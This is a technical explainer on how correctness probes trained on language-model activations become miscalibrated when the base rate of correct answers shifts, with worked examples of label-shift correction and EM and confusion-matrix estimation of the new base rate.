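# How the calibration of answer-correctness probes depends on the base rate of correct answers

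## Correctness probes, base rates and calibration

A large language model's wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is right. That probability depends on the base rate, the share of the probe's training questions that the model answered correctly. If the base rate was 70%, every probability the probe outputs reflects that 70%, and may be misleading on questions that the model gets right more or less often.

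### Building a probe

Training a correctness probe requires a set of questions with known answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave each question to a model and saved the activation, a list of numbers, at one layer for the question's last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then let the model answer and labelled the answer 1 if it was correct according to the reference and 0 if it was not. The probe is trained only on these activations and labels. Collecting the activations takes most of the computing time; fitting their probe took under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

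A probe that reads the last token of the question predicts whether the model will answer correctly, since the model has written nothing yet. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer, and their probe reads the last token before the answer begins. They chose this position from seven candidates because it performed consistently across models and datasets. For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, they took 5,120 numbers from layer 24 for each of 9,987 sampled answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. A second language model graded the answers, and the researchers found one real grading error when they audited a sample of 200. By this grading, 73.5% of the training answers were correct.

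The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a single number called the intercept. The product w·h multiplies each activation value by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. Xi and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, but not on b, which keeps the thousands of weights from overfitting the ten thousand examples.

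Turning the formula round shows what the intercept does. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)): 0 for 50%, 1.39 for 80% (odds of four to one), −1.39 for 20%. For the probe,

ln(p/(1−p)) = w·h + b

so b adds the same amount to the log-odds of every answer, whatever the activation looks like.

If the activations carried no information about correctness, the best weights would all be zero, the best intercept b would be ln(0.735/0.265) = 1.02, and the probe would output 73.5% for every answer. If the activations do carry information, the outputs vary between answers, but at the best fit their mean over the training data still equals the training base rate. This is because the slope of the training loss with respect to b, which is the sum of (prediction − label) over the training answers, is zero at the best fit.

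The intercept b need not equal the log-odds of the base rate, because the average of a curved function generally differs from the function of the average. *Statistical thinking in simulation design* (Guo, Li and Rudolph, 2023) makes this point for simulated data. If w·h were +3 for half the answers and −3 for the other half, an intercept of 1.02, the log-odds of 73.5%, would give a mean prediction of only 55%. b would have to be about 2.9 to raise the mean to 73.5%.

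*On the Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (2017) proves that the base rate affects only the intercept of a logistic regression in one special case. If the inputs are binary and the model has as many coefficients as there are distinct input patterns, multiplying the number of examples in one class by a whole number leaves every other fitted coefficient unchanged. This isn't guaranteed for a probe with thousands of continuous inputs and a penalty on its weights, but the special case is still a good guide, and most of the base rate's effect should be on the intercept.

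Some probes produce a score instead of a probability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the activations for correct and wrong answers separately, then score a new question by how far its activations lie along the line between the two averages, measured from the midpoint. Each class contributes one average however many examples it has, so the class frequencies do not directly affect the score, but they do matter when someone converts it into a probability.

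### Measuring the ranking and the scale

A probe is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 answers scored 80%, about 80 should be correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this condition as P(correct | score = p) = p in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. The probe that assigns 73.5% to every answer meets it perfectly on its own training data, so a probe can be calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

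A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by score and plots the share correct in each bin against the bin's mean score. A perfectly calibrated probe lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a ten-bin diagram for a model that forecasts events. The probe stays close to the diagonal, while the confidence the model states in words drops below it for scores above 0.5.

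Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For example, if 48 of 60 answers scored 0.9 are correct, and 6 of 40 scored 0.3 are correct, the shares correct are 0.80 and 0.15. The gaps are then 0.10 and 0.15, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Small samples inflate ECE because it counts chance gaps in either direction as error. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on all 10,000 TriviaQA test answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random draws of 500 of them.

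AUROC instead measures the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. If correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank answers well even if its scores are poor estimates of the probability of being correct. In the forecasting work, the probe and the stated confidence have nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE is less than half as large (0.044 against 0.093).

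The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so a prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better, but what counts as a low score depends on the base rate. A probe that always predicts the true base rate π gets a Brier score of π(1−π), which is 0.20 where the model is right 73% of the time and 0.06 where it is right 7% of the time. A low Brier score on a very hard dataset may therefore be very weak evidence that a probe is good.

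When the model's answer to a question varies between samples, the outcome that a probe predicts needs a definition. Yang and colleagues distinguish the correctness of one sampled answer from the model's success rate on the question over many samples. For a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, a score of 0.7 has zero squared error against the success rate and an average squared error of 0.21 against single answers. Both targets give the same base rate when averaged over a dataset.

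Now add a constant to every log-odds, which is what a change of intercept does. Consider 100 answers that a probe has split into two equal groups, with scores that are exactly right to begin with:

| | Original probe | After adding 2 to every log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the 50 stronger answers (40 correct) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Score of the 50 weaker answers (10 correct) | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
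| ECE | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The ranking of the answers has not changed, so AUROC stays the same. But the scores are now badly calibrated, because answers that are correct 20% of the time get a score of 65%. The tables in *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models* (2019) list classification accuracy separately with and without an intercept adjustment, and note that the adjustment does not affect AUROC. Anyone who evaluates a probe on a new dataset by AUROC alone will miss this kind of calibration error.

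### What people do with the number

Whether the error matters depends on how the probe is used. A system can abstain by ranking its answers and keeping a fixed share. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), keeping the 70% of answers that a probe scored highest gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when the ranking used surface features of the text. Adding a constant to every log-odds would not change which answers are in the top 70%.

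Miscalibration matters more when decisions depend on fixed thresholds. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for locally run models that compares probes' probabilities with cutoffs. It uses one probe before generation to decide whether a way of answering is worth trying, and another afterwards to decide whether to deliver the answer, try a more resource-intensive method, or hand the question to a person. If handing over a question is 0.4 times as bad as delivering a wrong answer, the sensible cutoff for delivery is 60%. With that cutoff, the original probe in the table's example delivers 50 answers, 10 of them wrong, while the shifted probe delivers all 100, 50 of them wrong. Alkiek and colleagues calibrate their probes and choose their cutoffs on held-out questions from the same task they test on, which is easier than calibrating on one task and testing on another.

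Routing, the practice of sending each question to one of several models, can depend even more on the absolute values of the predicted probabilities. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted each model's success before generation and used the predictions to choose a model, matching the best single model on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on activations can compete with more complex routers. But a router that compares predicted success across models is using different predictors, each fitted at its own base rate. If their intercepts are off by different amounts, the errors can change which model gets the question.

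Philosophers and some computer scientists also want to read a probe's output as the model's degree of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate under a strictly proper scoring rule (a rule, like the Brier score, that rewards stating one's true probability) and that the same decoding should work across domains. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, treat the calibrated outputs of a probe for whether statements are true as belief probabilities, and count how often a belief stays above a threshold once the model also considers other claims. If part of such a probability just reflects the share of positive examples in the probe's training set, that part is not the model's belief. A probe whose intercept must be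 reset for every domain also fits poorly with the proposal that the same decoding should work across domains.

### How far the base rate moves

None of this would matter much if models were about equally accurate everywhere. They are nowhere near it. Xi and colleagues report these accuracies for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Share correct | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9% | 0.99 |
| NQ-open (open factual questions) | 44.0% | −0.24 |
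| EntityQuestions (facts about named entities) | 26.7% | −1.01 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (hard short factual questions) | 6.6% | −2.65 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 94.4% | 2.82 |

The MATH-500 figure covers only the 70% of answers in which the model stated its confidence in a readable form, so accuracy on the full set may differ. A probe that always predicted 73.5%, the rate of correct answers in its training data, would have an ECE of 0.67 on SimpleQA-Verified. Yang and colleagues find an equally wide range of accuracy for the smaller Qwen3-8B, from 3.1% on SimpleQA-Verified to 93.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

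The base rate depends on the model, questions, prompt and grading. On GSM8K, the six models tested by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues answered only 10.7% to 44.3% of questions correctly when prompted with three worked examples. On a coding benchmark where Lugoloobi and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of five attempts works, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solves 14% of problems and GPT-OSS-20B, at its highest reasoning setting, solves 79%. Grading rules also affect the base rate. Xi and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error, whereas the original SimpleQA scheme puts it in a separate category. Sampling temperature matters less. When Yang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's temperature to a quarter of its recommended value, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.4% to 61.4%.

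The log-odds of a correct answer are 3.64 lower on SimpleQA-Verified than on TriviaQA. Under label shift, where the distribution of activations stays the same among correct answers and among wrong ones, the probe's intercept should fall by the full 3.64. Under covariate shift, where the distribution of activations changes but the probability of being correct given an activation does not, the intercept should stay the same.

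## What theory predicts when the base rate changes

Whether to lower the intercept by 3.64 or leave it alone depends on what stays the same between the source (the data a probe learned from) and the target (the data it is now used on). Let h be an activation, y the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), and π and π′ the base rates on the source and the target. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) that leaves P(h | y) fixed, and covariate shift as a change in P(h) that leaves P(y | h) fixed. The base rate usually changes in both cases, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 40% does not by itself show which kind of shift has happened.

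### Correcting the scores under label shift

Suppose an activation h occurs with probability density f₁(h) among correct answers and f₀(h) among wrong ones. On the source, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with this activation is correct:

odds = π/(1−π) × f₁(h)/f₀(h)

The first factor is the odds before anyone looks at the activation. The second is the evidence that the activation provides. Label shift leaves f₁ and f₀ as they were, so on the target only the first factor changes, from π/(1−π) to π′/(1−π′). Taking logarithms gives the correction:

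new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(π′) − logit(π)

where logit(π) is the log-odds of π.

If a probe from a dataset where the model is right 70% of the time is used on one where the model is right 40% of the time, a score of 0.80 should fall to 0.53. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4. The odds of a correct answer in the source dataset are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the activation must have multiplied them by 4/2.33 = 1.71. In the target dataset the odds start at 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and the same evidence raises them to 1.14, which is a probability of 0.53. Every score falls by the same 1.25 on the log-odds scale but by different amounts on the probability scale, where a score of 0.99 drops only to 0.97.

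Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, trace this result, for a known target base rate, to a 1995 textbook by Bishop and a 2001 paper by Elkan. Tasche (2013), in *The Law of Total Odds*, states the same relation as an invariance, in which the ratio of an answer's odds to the whole dataset's odds is the same on source and target. In the example, this ratio is 1.71 on both.

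The derivation treats the probe's output as the true probability of a correct answer given h, which no real probe achieves. The correction is still exact if the probe meets the much weaker condition of being calibrated on its source, even if it ranks answers badly. If P(h | y) is fixed, then the distribution of anything computed from h is also fixed within each class, as Lipton and colleagues prove in a one-line lemma. This includes the probe's score, so the argument works with the score in place of the activation. If 80% of answers scored 0.80 are correct on the source, 53% of answers with that score will be correct on the target. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) prove the corresponding result for bins of scores in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*.

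Podkopaev and Ramdas also give an example in which a perfect predictor loses its calibration. They draw points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for each class, so the exact probabilities can be computed. The classes are equally common on the source, but the second class makes up 80% of the points on the target. If the perfect source predictor were calibrated on the target, about half of the points it gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of belonging to the second class would belong to it. By the formula above, the true probabilities for these points on the target run from 0.73 to 0.86.

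The proviso about source calibration matters more when the base rate changes a lot. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that, when both base rates are known, the calibration error on the target is at most 2κ times the error on the source. Here κ is found by dividing each class's frequency on the target by its frequency on the source, then dividing the larger result by the smaller. For a move from 70% to 40%, κ is 3.5. For Qwen3-14B's move from TriviaQA to SimpleQA-Verified, it is 38. The bound is loose for most scores, but not near the top of the scale. After the correction from TriviaQA to SimpleQA-Verified, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.33 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.72. So if a probe outputs 0.99 where 0.95 would be right, its error on the source is 0.04, which is hard to see on a reliability diagram, but its error after the correction is 0.39, even though the correction is valid.

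### How large the uncorrected error is

If nobody corrects the probe, the size of the error depends on the base rates and on one property of the probe, its discrimination slope s. This slope is the mean prediction on correct answers, m₁, minus the mean prediction on wrong answers, m₀.

A probe that is calibrated on its source has a mean output equal to the source base rate:

π·m₁ + (1−π)·m₀ = π

Label shift leaves m₁ and m₀ alone, because each is an average within one class. Only their weights change, so the mean output on the target is

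π′·m₁ + (1−π′)·m₀ = π + (π′ − π)·s

The mean output therefore moves toward the new base rate, but covers only a fraction s of the distance. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, derived this result for lenders who forecast next year's default rate from last year's defaults and the current distribution of scores. Lipton and colleagues reason the same way about an imagined classifier for pneumonia. Its training data came from a period when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and in January it starts to flag 5%. Since the classifier still assumes the old rate whenever it is uncertain, they suspect that the true rate is above 5%. (Run backwards, the equation yields an estimate of π′ that needs no labels.)

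The gap between the mean output and the true base rate is (π′ − π)(1 − s), ignoring the sign. Getting from there to ECE takes one more step. The correct target scores differ from the probe's outputs by a constant on the log-odds scale, so every output errs in the same direction: all are too high if the base rate fell, and all are too low if it rose. No error in one bin cancels an error in another, and the average size of the errors equals the size of the average error:

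ECE = |π′ − π| × (1 − s)

The choice of bins does not affect ECE, because the errors within each bin also have the same sign. The formula applies to very large samples and does not include the inflation of ECE that small samples cause.

Since s lies between 0 and 1 for a calibrated probe, ECE cannot exceed the change in the base rate. It equals that change when the probe always outputs π, which gives s = 0. A probe that perfectly separates correct from wrong answers has s = 1 and zero ECE, because its outputs are all 0 or 1 and adding a constant to infinite log-odds doesn't change them. Weak probes have the largest errors because their activations contain little information about whether the answer is correct, so their outputs depend mostly on the base rate.

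Anyone who knows a probe's Brier score on its source can work out s without going back to the individual predictions. In a calibrated probe, a share p of the answers scored p are correct. Writing E for the average over the source, this makes m₁ equal to E[p²]/π and m₀ equal to (π − E[p²])/(1−π), and subtracting gives

s = (E[p²] − π²) / (π(1−π))

which is the variance of the outputs divided by π(1−π), the form in which Tasche states the fraction. The Brier score of a calibrated probe is E[p(1−p)] = π − E[p²]. Substituting this gives

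s = 1 − Brier / (π(1−π))

The denominator is the Brier score of a probe that always predicts π, so s measures how much of that score the probe has eliminated.

The probe that Xi and colleagues fitted to Ministral-3-8B, a smaller open model that reasons before it answers, gives a realistic value of s. The model answers 66.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and the probe has a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.023 on them. If we treat the probe as calibrated, s is 1 − 0.105/0.223 = 0.53. Under pure label shift, changing the base rate by 0.30 would give this probe an ECE of about 0.14.

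### A probe with three scores

To check these quantities in a small example, suppose a probe gives only high, middle or low scores. Correct answers get these scores with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The source base rate is 70%.

High scores then make up 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48% of the source answers. Of these, 0.42/0.48 = 87.5% are correct, so a calibrated probe outputs 0.875. The same calculation gives 0.70 for the middle score and 0.318 for the low one. Now let the base rate fall to 40% while the six probabilities stay as they are:

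| Output | Share of source answers | Correct on source | Share of target answers | Correct on target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 48% | 87.5% | 36% | 66.7% | 0.208 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 0.300 |
| 0.318 | 22% | 31.8% | 34% | 11.8% | 0.201 |

Weighting the errors by the target shares gives an ECE of 0.233. The mean output is 0.767 on correct answers and 0.544 on wrong ones, so s = 0.223, and the formula gives the same ECE, 0.30 × 0.777 = 0.233. The middle score has the largest error, the full 0.30, because it is equally common among correct and wrong answers. It therefore gives no evidence either way, and the probe outputs the old base rate.

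In *The Law of Total Odds*, Tasche also proves that the error is at least the change in base rate multiplied by the overlap between the two classes. The overlap is the sum, over all scores, of the smaller of the two classes' probabilities for that score. Here it is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the ECE had to be between 0.18 and 0.30.

This probe's AUROC is 0.76, close to that of the event-forecasting probe in the previous section, yet more than three quarters of the change in base rate turns into calibration error. AUROC measures how often a probe scores a correct answer above a wrong one, by any margin, while s depends on the size of the margin.

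Suppose a system delivers every answer that scores at least 60%. With the uncorrected probe, it delivers the high and middle groups, which make up 66% of all answers, and 55% of those are correct. With corrected scores, it delivers only the high group, which makes up 36% of all answers, and 67% of those are correct. The Brier score on the target is 0.187 with the correction and 0.244 without it. Always predicting 40% would score 0.240, so by this measure the uncorrected probe is slightly worse than a constant, even though its scores contain real information about each answer.

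The calibration error after a shift depends on the source base rate as well as the size of the shift. If the same three-score probe is fitted on data where the model is right 95% of the time, its outputs are close together, at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.79. The evidence in the activations is as strong as before, but s falls to 0.08, and a drop of 0.30 in the base rate now gives an ECE of 0.28. Training a probe on a dataset where the model is nearly always right is therefore risky if the probe will be used on other datasets.

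### When the scores keep their meaning

Under covariate shift the same drop in accuracy needs no correction. Leave the three outputs and their meanings alone, so that answers scored 0.875 are still correct 87.5% of the time, and change only how often each score occurs, to 5% high, 15% middle and 80% low. Accuracy is now

0.05 × 0.875 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.318 = 0.40

The unadjusted probe has an ECE of zero. Its mean output has fallen with the base rate, because a calibrated probe's mean output must equal the base rate.

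Suppose someone notices that accuracy has fallen to 40% and applies the Bayes correction. The outputs become 0.667, 0.40 and 0.118, and their mean falls to 0.19, less than half the true accuracy. The probe was perfectly calibrated before the correction and now has an ECE of about 0.22. A system with a cutoff of 60% would start to withhold the middle group of answers, 70% of which are correct. In this example, correcting under covariate shift does about as much harm as failing to correct under label shift, which gave an ECE of 0.233, so neither choice is a safe default.

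The distribution of unlabelled scores on the target may not reveal whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred. After the label shift in the table, the three scores occurred with shares of 36%, 30% and 34%. Covariate shift could produce the same shares, but the outputs would then still be calibrated, and accuracy would be 63% rather than the 40% under label shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu et al., 2020) makes the general point that several assumptions can fit the same observations and imply different courses of action.

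Knowing the target accuracy helps a good deal in distinguishing label shift from covariate shift. If the accuracy is 40%, a mean output of 0.63 from the unadjusted probe is consistent with label shift, and a mean of 0.40 with covariate shift. Neither match is proof, because errors at different scores could cancel in the mean.

Covariate shift also requires more of a probe than label shift does. Label shift in the activations always carries over to the score, but Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that covariate shift carries over in general only if the score is sufficient, meaning that it retains all the information about correctness in the activations. A probe that reduces 5,120 numbers to one will rarely produce a sufficient score. Suppose the answers scored 0.70 are an even mixture of two types, one correct 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the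 activations distinguish the types but the score does not. If the second type makes up 90% of the answers scored 0.70 in a new domain, only 54% of those answers will be correct, even though the probability of being correct given the full activation has not changed.

Even if P(y | h) is perfectly stable, a probe must still estimate it from finite data. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the estimate may be good where the source data are dense and poor where the target data lie. For example, a linear fit to activations from trivia questions may not describe activations from mathematics problems.

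### Which shift to expect from correctness data

Schölkopf and colleagues choose between the two assumptions based on whether the classifier predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. They assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects does not depend on how often each cause occurs. In one of their examples, the basic machinery of gene splicing may be the same in species with different genomes, so a model that predicts splicing from the genome should tolerate a change in its inputs, which is covariate shift. In handwritten digit recognition, the label causes the input, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If people write more 7s, the appearance of a 7 stays the same, so label shift is the natural assumption. Medical diagnosis is the usual example of predicting a cause from its effect, because diseases cause symptoms.

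On a literal reading, correctness probes are like the splicing model. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) record the activation at the last token of the prompt before they sample five responses to each problem and grade them. The grade therefore cannot have caused the activation. The model's state leads to the answer, which leads to the grade. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the same situation in weather forecasting, where today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, and calls label shift incoherent there. If correctness probes are like weather forecasts, their intercepts should not change with the base rate.

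However, Schölkopf and colleagues assume that cause and effect have no hidden common cause, and here they probably have one. A probe reads one layer at one token, but the model also uses other layers and earlier tokens to write its answer. Whether the model learned the relevant fact in training affects both the activation and, through those other layers and tokens, the answer. The activation is then more like a symptom of knowing the fact, and the probe more like a diagnostic test. If a new domain changes only the proportion of facts that the model knows, and the activations for known and unknown facts each look the same as before, the result is close to label shift.

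Xi and colleagues found that their probe mainly separates the questions a model knows from those it doesn't, and is much worse at picking the right answer from several attempts at one question. Among attempts at the same question, its AUROC is 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. On every dataset, this within-question AUROC is 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the overall AUROC. So the score seems to reflect knowledge of the question more than the luck of a particular attempt. But the argument for label shift also requires that a known answer in one domain produce the same activations as a known answer in another, which these results do not show.

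Which prediction is right depends on why the probe gives a score of 0.70. The model may have a 70% chance of answering each of these questions correctly on any attempt. That success rate would stay the same in any dataset, which is covariate shift. Alternatively, the model may always get 70 of every 100 such questions right and always get the other 30 wrong, with the probe too noisy to tell the two groups apart. In a dataset with a lower base rate, a larger share of the questions scored 0.70 would then be ones the model always gets wrong, so the score would be too high, which is label shift. Real datasets very likely contain both kinds of question, so the best change of intercept may lie somewhere between zero and the full correction.

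Even the second story gives label shift only approximately, because models sometimes guess right and sometimes slip on things they know. Suppose known answers are correct 95% of the time and unknown ones 10%, and that a new domain changes only the share of known answers, again taking accuracy from 70% to 40%. Working through Bayes' rule for known and unknown answers, instead of correct and wrong ones, gives these values:

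| Source score | True share correct on target | Score after the label-shift correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The correction goes slightly too far, but it is a great deal better than leaving the scores alone.

How people assemble the target dataset can matter more than the causal order. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out, reweighting data by class always produces label shift, because it does not change the distribution within each class. If a researcher discards correct answers at random until 40% of the remaining answers are correct, the Bayes correction applies exactly, whatever the causal order. Such an experiment can confirm the formula, but it can't show which shift occurs between real domains. Selecting questions instead by a property that the activation fully encodes, such as their topic, leaves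 P(y | h) unchanged and produces covariate shift. Selecting questions that a different model failed may produce neither kind of shift, because the two models' failures are related but not identical.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both assumptions can hold at once when the activation fully determines whether the answer is correct. In that case s = 1 and no correction is needed. The better a probe separates correct from wrong answers, the less it matters which assumption is true.

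### When neither quantity is stable

Both P(h | y) and P(y | h) may change when the domain changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists this as a third type of shift, called concept shift. The taxonomy in Tasche's 2022 paper defines concept shift a little differently and adds a residual category for everything else. Tasche remarks that it is hardly possible to say anything specific about these types, since their definitions do not tie the target to the source in any particular way. For correctness probes, one can still work out some plausible cases.

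The simplest case is a change in the grading rules. The questions, answers and activations stay the same, but a stricter grader rejects three in seven of the answers that used to pass, chosen at random. Accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. In the three-score example, the shares correct fall from 87.5%, 70% and 31.8% to 50%, 40% and 18.2%. The scores occur as often as before, so the probe's mean output stays at 0.70 and its ECE is 0.30, equal to the full change in the base rate. A better probe would not have a lower ECE. The Bayes correction helps but leaves an ECE of 0.09, because it changes the high score to 0.667 when the correct value is now 0.50.

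The activations may also stop being informative. Features that indicate a well-known fact in trivia may not indicate a sound derivation in mathematics. In the extreme case, the three scores occur as often as on the source, but 40% of the answers are correct at every score. The outputs of 0.875 and 0.70 are then too high, and the output of 0.318 is too low. ECE is 0.34, which is more than the 0.30 change in the base rate. Under label shift, the ECE of a probe that was calibrated on its source can't exceed that change. The Bayes correction reduces ECE to 0.19. No change of intercept could remove the error completely, because it would move all three outputs in the same direction.

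If a probe was well calibrated on its source and its ECE on a large target sample clearly exceeds the ceiling of |π′ − π|, label shift cannot be the whole explanation. An ECE below the ceiling is less informative, since all three kinds of shift can produce one. Finding out whether the weights on the activations need to change as well as the intercept requires graded answers from the new domain.

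## Estimating the new base rate without labels

The label-shift correction needs the target base rate π′, which is unknown when the answers are ungraded. The probe's scores can help estimate it, because under label shift a dataset with fewer correct answers has fewer high scores. One method applies the Bayes correction repeatedly until the estimate stops changing. Another counts how many scores exceed a cutoff.

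### The EM algorithm

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate π′ from the source base rate π and the classifier's outputs on the target. For a correctness probe, the steps are:

1. Set the estimate q to π.
2. Adjust every output p as if q were the target base rate: adjusted p = (q/π)·p / [(q/π)·p + ((1−q)/(1−π))·(1−p)]
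3. Replace q with the average of the adjusted outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

Step 2 is the Bayes correction written in probabilities instead of log-odds. Each iteration applies it to the probe's original outputs, so the adjustments do not compound. When the procedure stops, q is the estimate of π′ and the adjusted outputs are the corrected scores.

The three-score probe illustrates the procedure. The true base rate of correct answers is 70% on the source and 40% on the target. On the target, 36% of answers get the high score, 30% the middle score and 34% the low score.

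| Round | q before | High | Middle | Low | Average (new q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.875 | 0.700 | 0.318 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.838 | 0.633 | 0.257 | 0.579 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.805 | 0.579 | 0.216 | 0.537 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.777 | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.505 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.118 | 0.400 |

After step 2, the probe is calibrated for a dataset with base rate q. By the formula for the uncorrected error, its mean output on the target then lies a fraction s of the way from q to π′, where s is the discrimination slope of the adjusted probe. Each round closes that fraction of the remaining gap. Here s is 22% to 24%, and q comes within 0.01 of π′ after 14 rounds. In a simulation with neural networks that classified about 90% of cases correctly, Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds.

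The procedure converges slowly when the probe is weak. If s is 0.05, a program that stops once q changes by less than 0.001 can stop while q is still 0.02 from its limit. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, stop when the change is below one millionth or after 1,000 rounds.

The procedure is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the grades are missing, and if they were available, the best estimate of the base rate would be the share of correct answers. EM fills in each missing grade with the current probability that the answer is correct (the expectation step), then averages these probabilities to get a new estimate of the base rate (the maximization step).

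What EM maximizes is the likelihood, the probability of the observed target data as a function of q. If the base rate is q, an activation h occurs on the target with density q·f₁(h) + (1−q)·f₀(h). Nobody has to estimate f₁ or f₀, which would be hopeless with 5,120 numbers per activation. By Bayes' rule, f₁(h) is p/π times the overall source density of h, and f₀(h) is (1−p)/(1−π) times the same density. That density does not depend on q, so the log-likelihood is a constant plus

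Σ ln[q·p/π + (1−q)·(1−p)/(1−π)]

with one term for each target answer. Setting its slope to zero gives the condition that q equals the average adjusted output, which is where EM stops.

In the three-score example, if the base rate is q, the expected shares of high, middle and low scores are 0.2 + 0.4q, 0.3 and 0.5 − 0.4q. At q = 0.40 these are 36%, 30% and 34%, which match the observed shares exactly. At q = 0.70 they are 48%, 30% and 22%, and a sample of 100 answers with the observed shares is about 85 times less probable than at q = 0.40.

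Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that EM cannot get stuck at a lower local peak of the likelihood, as Saerens and colleagues had warned it might. Each term of the log-likelihood is the logarithm of a linear function of q, so the sum is concave and has no lower peaks. Any standard optimizer would find the same estimate as EM.

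### Counting scores above a cutoff

The older method starts by choosing a cutoff and calling every score above it positive. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that score above the cutoff, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that do. Graded source data give both rates, and label shift keeps them fixed. The positive rate on the target is then π′·TPR + (1−π′)·FPR, and solving for π′ gives

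π′ = (observed positive rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a cutoff between the middle and low scores, the three-score probe has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5. On the target, 66% of answers score above the cutoff, so the estimated base rate is (0.66 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.40. A cutoff between the high and middle scores gives the same result, (0.36 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.40.

Saerens and colleagues call this the confusion-matrix method, after the table of predicted against actual classes that contains these rates. Lipton and colleagues developed it for modern classifiers under the name black-box shift estimation (BBSE), and later learned that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966. They also proved error bounds, which grow as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes. For a probe, the estimator divides by TPR minus FPR, so a small difference between the two magnifies any sampling error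 in the observed positive rate.

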